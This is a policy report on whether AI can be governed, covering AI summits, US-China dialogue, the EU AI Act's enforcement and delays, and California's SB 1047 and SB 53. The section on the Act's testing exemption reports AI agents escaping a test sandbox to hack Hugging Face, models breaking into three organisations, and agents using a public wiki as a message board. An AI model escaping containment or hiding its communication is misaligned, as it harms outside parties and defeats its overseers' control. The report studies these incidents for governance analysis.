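The first ratio would be higher if the steady lag of Chinese models were not already counted. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models is largely the same fact. The second ratio is based on a probability of perhaps 0.8 that governments would permit these releases if the pessimists are right, and 0.5 if the optimists are right.

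This report does not grade Moonshot's cut because the company chose to make it, for a limited purpose, and a small reduction was likely whether or not released models can be governed. The cut would have been evidence about the capacity to govern them if a government had told Moonshot to make the model useless for hacking and the company had tried and failed.

The order against Anthropic is weak evidence about capacity because even pessimists accept that a company can switch off a hosted service. It is better evidence about will, because the government acted against a leading American company within three days of the launch. But the government withdrew the order after 18 days, and Anthropic's account suggests that the danger was small, so the episode doesn't show whether the government would keep such a control in place if it had serious downsides.

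Multiplying the ratios gives about 1.3 in the pessimists' favour on capacity and 1.1 on will. The time-limited verdict fits the events a little better than either rival because its supporters expected governments to control hosted models while open ones followed some months behind. Their case would be stronger if an open-weight model matched an ability for which regulators had required safeguards in closed models. A long-lasting, enforced agreement between the United States and China to withhold the weights of models with such abilities would favour the optimists, provided no developer elsewhere published an equivalent.

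## Will rival states agree on limits?

A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous AI models would need the support of both the United States and China. Governments have discussed the risks of AI at four summits since 2023, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed them in 2026. None of these meetings has yet produced a limit on chips, training runs or model releases, but they can show how much governments were willing to promise and whether any of them kept their promises.

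### Four summits

None of the summits produced a binding text. They differed in who signed, what the signers promised and how much attention safety received.

| Summit | Signers | Main promises | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Identify shared risks and study them together | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China; 16 companies | Governments: work out thresholds for severe risk. Companies: publish safety frameworks | Main subject, alongside innovation and inclusion |
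| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Widen access to AI and make it sustainable | One aim among many |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China | Share the benefits of AI through voluntary projects | One of seven themes |

The Bletchley Declaration recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Ministers in Seoul went slightly further by agreeing to work out, before the next summit, at what point a model's risks become severe enough to require action. China took part in Seoul but did not sign.

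France hosted the next summit and widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and public services. The Paris statement calls for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", so safety is only one of seven goals. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the organisers moved the international scientific assessment of AI risks to a side event. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for President Macron, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had seen a leaked draft of the statement, called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

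A year later in New Delhi, the United States and Britain signed again. The declaration called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but contained no concrete commitments, so they had little to object to. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The number of signatures had roughly tripled since Bletchley, but the promises on safety had become vaguer, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how willing governments were to act.

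### What the companies promised in Seoul

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework would explain how the company tested for severe risks, what level of risk it considered intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that level. If no safeguard could keep the risk low enough, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

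These commitments are a better test than the governments' declarations because they had a deadline and anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025, including ten of the original sixteen signers. Several had published in the last days before the Paris summit, and xAI met the deadline only with a draft. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu AI were among the six signers missing from METR's list. No government penalised those six, because the commitments included no penalties.

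Following a framework, however, can be harder than writing one. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it did not publish safety information about the model until weeks later. Time reported that August that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, though Google said it was keeping them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

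Anthropic made the largest retreat. Its earlier policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, though it can still choose to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while others went ahead.

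Kaplan's argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep training, but it has some merit. If one developer pauses alone, it bears all the disadvantages and the others can overtake it, so a less careful developer may produce the same dangerous model a few months later. A rule binding every leading developer would remove this problem, and only governments can make one. Kaplan's reasoning therefore supports regulation about as much as it excuses Anthropic for continuing to train.

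The companies' behavior fits the pessimists' forecast that they would follow easy rules and escape burdensome ones. But that forecast was about laws, and no government tried to make one in Seoul. The companies' retreats show how weak voluntary promises are under competition, but they don't show what the companies would have done if they had faced a large fine.

### Three explanations of Paris

Transformer blamed national self-interest for what happened in Paris. It argued that every country would be safer if all of them acted, but that each prefers to promote its own companies and leave the sacrifices to others.

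Rivalry explains why France used a safety summit to advertise Mistral, but it explains less well which countries signed the summit statements. China, the main rival of the United States, signed the Paris statement. Both countries had signed at Bletchley, a year after Washington imposed its chip controls. Britain is not competing with either of them for the lead, yet it refused to sign in Paris. Its official complaint was that the text was too weak because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington.

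Others attribute the result to the change of government in Washington, which probably explains part of it but not all. Trump had returned to office three weeks before the summit and had revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day. It is hard to imagine the Biden administration, which went to Bletchley, giving Vance's speech. But American interest in talks about AI risk revived in 2026, when Trump was still president.

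The third explanation is that Paris was part of a cycle in which governments pay attention to safety after a scare and lose interest when nothing terrible happens. Bletchley took place less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT surprised the public, and by the time of Paris the novelty had worn off. This explanation fits the whole sequence, but it could fit almost any sequence, because a supporter can describe any decline or recovery in interest as part of the cycle. It can be tested only if someone can identify the scare behind each change.

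Trump administration officials at first showed little interest in continuing the talks with China that Biden began. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper story based on interviews with officials, attributes their change of mind to alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model. If that account is right, alarm largely explains when governments talk, though rivalry still seems the best explanation of how little they promise.

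### Washington and Beijing resume talks

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following a meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping the previous November. The talks went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. However, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists a more mixed Chinese delegation, with the ministries for science and for information technology as well as the foreign ministry.

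In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments announced the agreement. But their officials did not hold a second round of AI talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

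They settled some of the details during Xi's visit to Washington in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's description of a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks aren't limited to machines far more capable than people.) The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. The two governments also agreed to open a channel to communicate about AI incidents, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both announced it.

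Such a channel could be useful even if neither side trusts the other. If an AI agent running on American servers broke into the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would not know at first whether this was a military attack, a crime or a malfunction. A quick and credible explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation. China also had its own reason to want a channel. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

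The channel is also easier to check than most promises about AI, because a caller knows if the other side doesn't answer. Older channels have failed this way. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The new channel could also fail before anyone calls, because the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but a government might not want to report a failure in its own military systems as a national security threat.

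Neither president was willing to go much further. ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both had rejected calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's account of the Washington talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). He also wanted each country to develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other, which sounds like a complaint about chip controls.

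### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The two governments then gave different accounts of what they had agreed about AI.

The American account comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an agreement that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He adds that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These promises differ because a drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first, but might be allowed under the second if a person had ordered the operation.

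Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, according to Trump, they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation designed to control or suppress AI.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication about AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The only agreement it reports is an action plan for relations in general, and it does not mention military decisions. A longer Chinese version by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, says Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, but it does not mention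 a military pledge either.

Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. Leaders often agree to things in conversation that their officials leave out of published accounts, and keeping AI under human control is close to the same idea. But both governments confirmed the narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, so China's silence this time is a reason for caution. Even if Beijing had confirmed the pledge, an outside observer could not easily check it, because a person who approves every strike in two seconds would still technically count as involved.

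Later the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a "peace declaration" that shows how hard the next step would be. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused talks on three-way nuclear cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. The same objection would apply to a cap on AI computing power. China has a fraction of America's chips and could see a freeze as a way to keep it behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan in 1946.

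### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have also returned to AI safety. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The call was an initiative of President Macron, whose February 2025 summit had sidelined safety. The signers promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

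The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the text on an alert system. Without them, the system would miss many of the incidents that matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, and they can report on two of the most capable families of models. But both had already signed a similar text in Seoul, so their new signatures add little information. It would be more informative to see whether they send alerts that embarrass them.

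Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, but the UN has little power over the two that matter most here. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

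Guterres has set a date, so readers can check in November 2027 whether governments have responded. His appeal is not evidence that they will, because a Secretary-General would probably make it whether or not governments were about to cooperate. Drafting the framework is not the main obstacle, since researchers have already written a full treaty and proposed ways to verify it, and the American government objects to global governance itself.

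### What an unverified promise can prove

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed to ban biological weapons. The treaty was binding but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. Anyone who took the Soviet signature as strong evidence of restraint would have been badly wrong for almost two decades.

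The AI declarations are weaker than that treaty because they are not binding. They can't test capacity, because nobody has tried to apply a control. They are also limited evidence of will, because governments give up little by signing them. Suppose the probability that a government signs a safety declaration that requires it to give up nothing is 0.9 if the optimists are right and 0.7 if the pessimists are. A signature then favours the optimists by a factor of only about 1.3.

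A refusal to sign would be more informative. On the same figures, its probability is 0.1 if the optimists are right and 0.3 if the pessimists are, so it favours the pessimists by a factor of 3. Signing is what Van Evera calls a hoop test, and governments that will not even sign look very unlikely to accept real limits. For Paris, a ratio of 1.5 seems fair, because the statement was hardly about safety and Britain's stated reason for refusing was that it lacked substance.

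The grades below compare the optimistic verdict with the pessimistic one on will. Every event has a ratio of 1 on capacity.

| Event | Will |
|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul declarations | Weak, for the optimistic (1.3) |
| American and British refusals in Paris | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.5) |
| New Delhi declaration | None (1) |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Weak, for the optimistic (2) |
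| Shenzhen statements on human control | Weak, for the optimistic (1.2) |
| Paris Call and Guterres's appeal | None (1) |
| No limit that a rival can check by December 2026 | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.3) |

The dialogue and the channel get the highest ratio because two rivals set them up together, under an American administration that had at first shown no interest in them. The chance of this happening was perhaps 0.6 if the optimists are right and 0.3 if the pessimists are, which gives a ratio of 2. A pessimist could reasonably raise the second figure, since Washington and Moscow kept a hotline throughout the later Cold War while they built thousands of warheads. Raising it to 0.5 would lower the ratio to 1.2. The Shenzhen statements add little because they came out of the same talks and the two accounts do not match.

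The last row records that rival states have not agreed on a verifiable limit. Even optimists would not have expected one within three years of the first summit, so 0.75 seems right as the probability they would have given this outcome. For pessimists, the probability is about 0.97. The companies' retreats from their Seoul promises get no grade, because they are evidence about companies rather than governments.

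The ratios multiply to about 1.6 in the optimists' favour, which is weak evidence. If we used the pessimist's figure for the channel, the product would be almost exactly 1. The diplomacy of these three years therefore doesn't give anyone a good reason to change sides.

The record of talks fits the view that AI can be governed only for a limited time slightly better than it fits the optimists' view. Even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given level of ability fell 27-fold in the three years between Bletchley and Shenzhen. In that time the two governments went from a joint statement about catastrophic harm to a channel for incidents they have not defined. If limits on training can work only while dangerous models need large clusters, negotiations at this speed could produce an agreement too late to restrain anything.

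The optimists predicted that rival states would accept limits once they saw the danger, and said six years after a serious shock would be a fair time to judge. Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, but it killed nobody, and both presidents refused to slow down afterwards. An optimist can fairly deny that it was a shock on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but one who counts it as a serious shock should expect the two states to agree by 2032 on a limit that each can check. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written definition of an incident, and the names of the officials who will answer the call, would be a modest start.

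## Do binding rules survive until they are enforced? The EU AI Act

Governments and companies could break their summit promises without paying a fine. The EU AI Act is binding, and the European Commission can punish companies that break it. But the Act has taken effect in stages since August 2024, which gave its opponents years to weaken or postpone the later parts. A good test of political will in Europe is whether those parts lasted until someone could enforce them. The Act's effect on companies since then is evidence about capacity, but that evidence covers only four months so far.

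### Two sets of rules

The Act regulates certain uses of AI and, separately, general-purpose AI models. It also bans a few practices outright and requires labels on deepfakes.

AI is high-risk under the Act if it is used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring, school admissions, policing, migration and access to essential services. AI that keeps a regulated product safe, such as software in a medical device, is also high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties depend on the use, so they cover a program that ranks job applicants even if its model is small and old.

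The rules on general-purpose models apply whatever customers use the models for. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a press release from July 2026, lists the basic duties. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risks include cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

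The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. About 3,200 H100s could do that in ninety days at 40 percent of full speed. Llama 3.1 took nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the basis for R1, took a third of it, so the presumption does not apply to V3. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, so the threshold is mainly a way to choose which models the Commission examines first.

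National authorities enforce most of the rules on uses. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

### The Code of Practice

The Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms, and a Code of Practice explains how to fulfil them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't must show this some other way.

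Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta refused to sign the Code, although a year earlier it had signed the Seoul commitments, which no government could enforce. The Act still applies to Meta, so its refusal isn't the open defiance that would count against the optimists. Mistral was missing from METR's list of published safety frameworks, but it signed the Code, which requires one.

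### Planned and actual dates

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* compares the original schedule with what happened.

| Step | Planned date | Actual or new date |
|---|---|---|
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | On time |
| Code of Practice ready | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | On time |
| Member states name national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Incomplete in July 2026 |
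| Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | On time |
| Duties for high-risk uses begin | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products begin | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older general-purpose models must comply | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, moved the two dates on which the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have begun.

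For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its developer later modifies it substantially. A recruitment program that goes on sale in 2027 would have been covered under the old dates, but can now stay on sale indefinitely without complying. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) The exemption matters little for frontier models because they change so quickly, but a bank may use the same software for a decade.

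*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's guide to the amendment, is nearly right in saying that nothing already in force was rolled back. But since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, and the amendment only requires them to support their staff in learning.

The amendment also made parts of the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Legislators strengthened EU-level enforcement while postponing duties that depend mostly on national authorities.

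### The case for delay

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the amendment, gives two main reasons for the new dates. Technical standards and national authorities were both late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

The argument about standards is reasonable, because a duty to use suitable data is vague and a standard can specify which checks a developer should run. Companies that follow an official European standard can presume that they meet the requirement it covers. Without one, they have to work out their own method and hope the regulator accepts it. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

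But legislators could have kept the date for high-risk systems and given developers a first year without fines. The duties on general-purpose models had begun that way. The Commission published its guidance, the Code of Practice, only 23 days before those duties began, but it kept the date and could not fine anyone for the first year.

The argument about national authorities is weaker, because the governments that approved the delay had caused part of the problem. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national contact point would supervise the market. The Future of Privacy Forum's list from the summer also names eight, three of them provisional. Appointing an authority takes money and staff but no new technology, so missing the deadline was mostly a failure of will.

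Companies had also lobbied for a delay, and the American government had objected to the draft Code. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause before the Act's main duties took effect. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. That September Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on Europe's economy for the Commission, called for a halt to the next stage of high-risk rules. In November the Commission proposed the delay as part of a wider effort to cut regulation and make European companies more competitive.

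The firms' lobbying won delays of 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for products, but none for general-purpose models. The duties on those models already applied when the Commission proposed the amendment, and the guidance on them was ready. These duties also fall on a few companies, most of them American, while the delay to the high-risk rules helped many European ones. Regulating foreign companies is politically easier, though Washington's objections made it harder in this case.

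The standards have to be ready by December 2027. The Commission had proposed that the duties start six months (for high-risk uses) or twelve months (for products) after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead, so companies know when the duties start, but finishing the standards early would not make the duties start sooner.

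### The first requests

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models and order developers to reduce risks. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before doing so, it normally holds a formal dialogue with the developer, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model itself breaks no rule.

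The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about the duties that apply only to them.

The Commission has not said exactly how many companies it questioned. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on a Euractiv report, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and an undisclosed number of advanced developers received questions about security. The security questions covered, for example, how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model and what they do with outside testers' advice. The two groups may overlap, so the total is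 known only to be more than 30.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests had left out some developers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among these at first. But in October the AI Office sent requests to both, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about two incidents that summer were insufficient, according to a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

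Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had therefore fined no developer of a general-purpose model.

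This pace is normal for the EU. The Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December and fined the company two years later. At the same pace, a fine for the incidents of summer 2026 would come around the end of 2028.

### Does the Act cover a developer's own tests?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests with an outside partner, because a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet.

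It is unclear whether the Act applies to either incident. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Read literally, that exemption covers tests that go wrong. Companies need to find out whether a model can hack before they sell it, and lawmakers did not want to regulate every experiment.

According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), Commission officials think the exemption stops protecting a company once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. Stanciuc reports that they could also argue that the companies failed to assess the risks properly. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything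 before a model's release, the word "development" would have little effect. The companies' lawyers could reply that Article 2(8) exempts early testing from the whole Act, including Article 55.

The exemption doesn't apply to testing "in real world conditions", which in the Act means planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face, so this limit on the exemption probably doesn't help the Commission.

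Anthropic's position may be weaker than OpenAI's. Faisal names the models in Anthropic's three incidents as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one. If Anthropic had put either of the two named models on the EU market before the tests, the exemption would not cover those tests even on a literal reading. But establishing this would require the dates of the tests, and supplying Mythos 5 to a few partners may not count as putting it on the market.

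A court may eventually have to decide which reading is correct. If it accepts the literal one, a developer could use a powerful unreleased model internally for months without any of these duties. The Act would then be weakest when a model is new and its developer understands it least. That would be a drafting flaw, which legislators could correct. They adopted the 2026 amendment less than eight months after the Commission proposed it.

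### Paper compliance and changed conduct

A company can fulfil many of its duties by producing documents. These documents are useful because a regulator can compare them with what the company later does. But a developer could write an excellent policy on containing its agents and still leave a test environment connected to the internet.

The duty to report incidents, which some American states now impose too, has already produced a report from OpenAI. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, Cornelißen writes. Article 55 requires a report without undue delay, but OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the incident for weeks, and the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, complained that incident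 reports "are not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about what the company will do.

The Hugging Face incident is less encouraging. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone, and the exemption for testing may mean OpenAI had no duty to report.

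Anthropic did change its conduct after its own incidents. According to Faisal, it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and told the affected organisations four days later. But it did this before the Commission could enforce anything. Its models had just broken into other people's computers, so it had good reasons to stop the tests regardless of the Act, including the risk of lawsuits. The answers to the Commission's November questions might show whether the Act led to any further changes, but the Commission has not published them.

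The most demanding duties rely on what developers say about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about how much compute they used and how their models performed in tests. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit. That is enough people to read developers' replies carefully and test a few models, but probably not to follow every leading developer's internal work.

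The Commission can appoint independent experts to test models, a panel of 60 scientists advises it, and employees can report violations through a secure channel. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission had the legal power to demand it.

An order that a company had strong reasons to resist would be a much better test than a request for documents. Suppose the Commission told OpenAI to suspend its cybersecurity tests until an outside expert had approved how it contains its agents. OpenAI could comply, go to court, or, as the pessimists would predict, withdraw its models from Europe and continue the tests in the United States. If it withdrew, it would lose one of the world's richest markets, so the threat of exclusion gives the EU considerable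 power over companies that want to sell there. The threat would give the EU much less power over a developer whose open weights Europeans had already downloaded.

### How much the Act proves so far

These ratios compare the optimistic verdict with the pessimistic one.

| Event | Capacity | Will |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models keep their dates | None (1) | Weak, for the optimistic (2) |
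| High-risk duties postponed | None (1) | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.5) |
| Leading developers stay in the EU and deal with the AI Office | Weak, for the optimistic (1.2) | None (1) |
| Commission sends requests and considers formal cases | None (1) | Weak, for the optimistic (1.3) |

The first event gets the highest ratio because legislators could easily have delayed the duties on general-purpose models, and companies and a powerful ally wanted them to. The probability that the dates would survive was perhaps 0.7 if the optimists are right and 0.35 if the pessimists are. A pessimist could say that the duties survived because they had cost developers little. Raising the 0.35 to 0.6 for that reason would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.2.

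The postponement is weaker evidence because most of the high-risk duties concern ordinary uses of AI rather than frontier models. It also fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's version of pessimism. They doubt governments can restrict powerful models and have more hope for rules on use, but the EU kept its rules on models and delayed many of its rules on use.

The evidence on capacity is slight because the Commission has so far required only information from developers, and even pessimists expect companies to obey rules that are easy to follow. This report does not grade the summer's incidents because they happened before the Commission could punish anyone and the Act may not have covered them.

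The ratios together favour the optimists on the question of will by a factor of about 1.7, but they would favour neither side if the pessimist's figure were used for the first event. Those who see control as time-limited would have expected much the same events. They would worry more about the speed of enforcement, because a fine at the end of 2028 would apply to models that had been out of date for two years.

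December 2027 will be a clearer test of whether the EU is willing to apply the high-risk duties. If legislators postpone them again even though the standards and national authorities are ready, the reasons they gave in 2026 will no longer explain the delay, and it would be moderate evidence for the pessimists.

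## Can one state bind the leading companies? California and after

The European Commission can exclude a company from a market of 27 countries. California is a single state, but Governor Newsom (2024) counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies there. The state's legislature has passed two bills on frontier models, both written by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

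### The two bills, clause by clause

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the final text of the later law, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of training compute, plus some costly fine-tuned versions | Over 10²⁶ operations, at any cost |
| Companies | Every developer of such a model, and operators of large computing clusters | Every developer of such a model, but most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
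| Safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to halt training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Liability and penalties | Damages, court orders, and fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute (30 percent for repeat violations) | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

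The most important clause in SB 1047 was the duty to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer could have completed all its paperwork and still lost in court if a judge decided it had been careless compared with its competitors. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it handles ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, but lets the company decide how cautious to be.

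The shutdown clause covered only copies under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to recall a model that other people had downloaded. But the duty of care extended to copies that other people held and to some altered versions, which would have made it legally risky to publish the weights of a very large model.

The largest fines in SB 1047 applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a training run that cost $500 million, they came to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework, so the publicity would matter more to a company than the fine.

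### The veto and the signature

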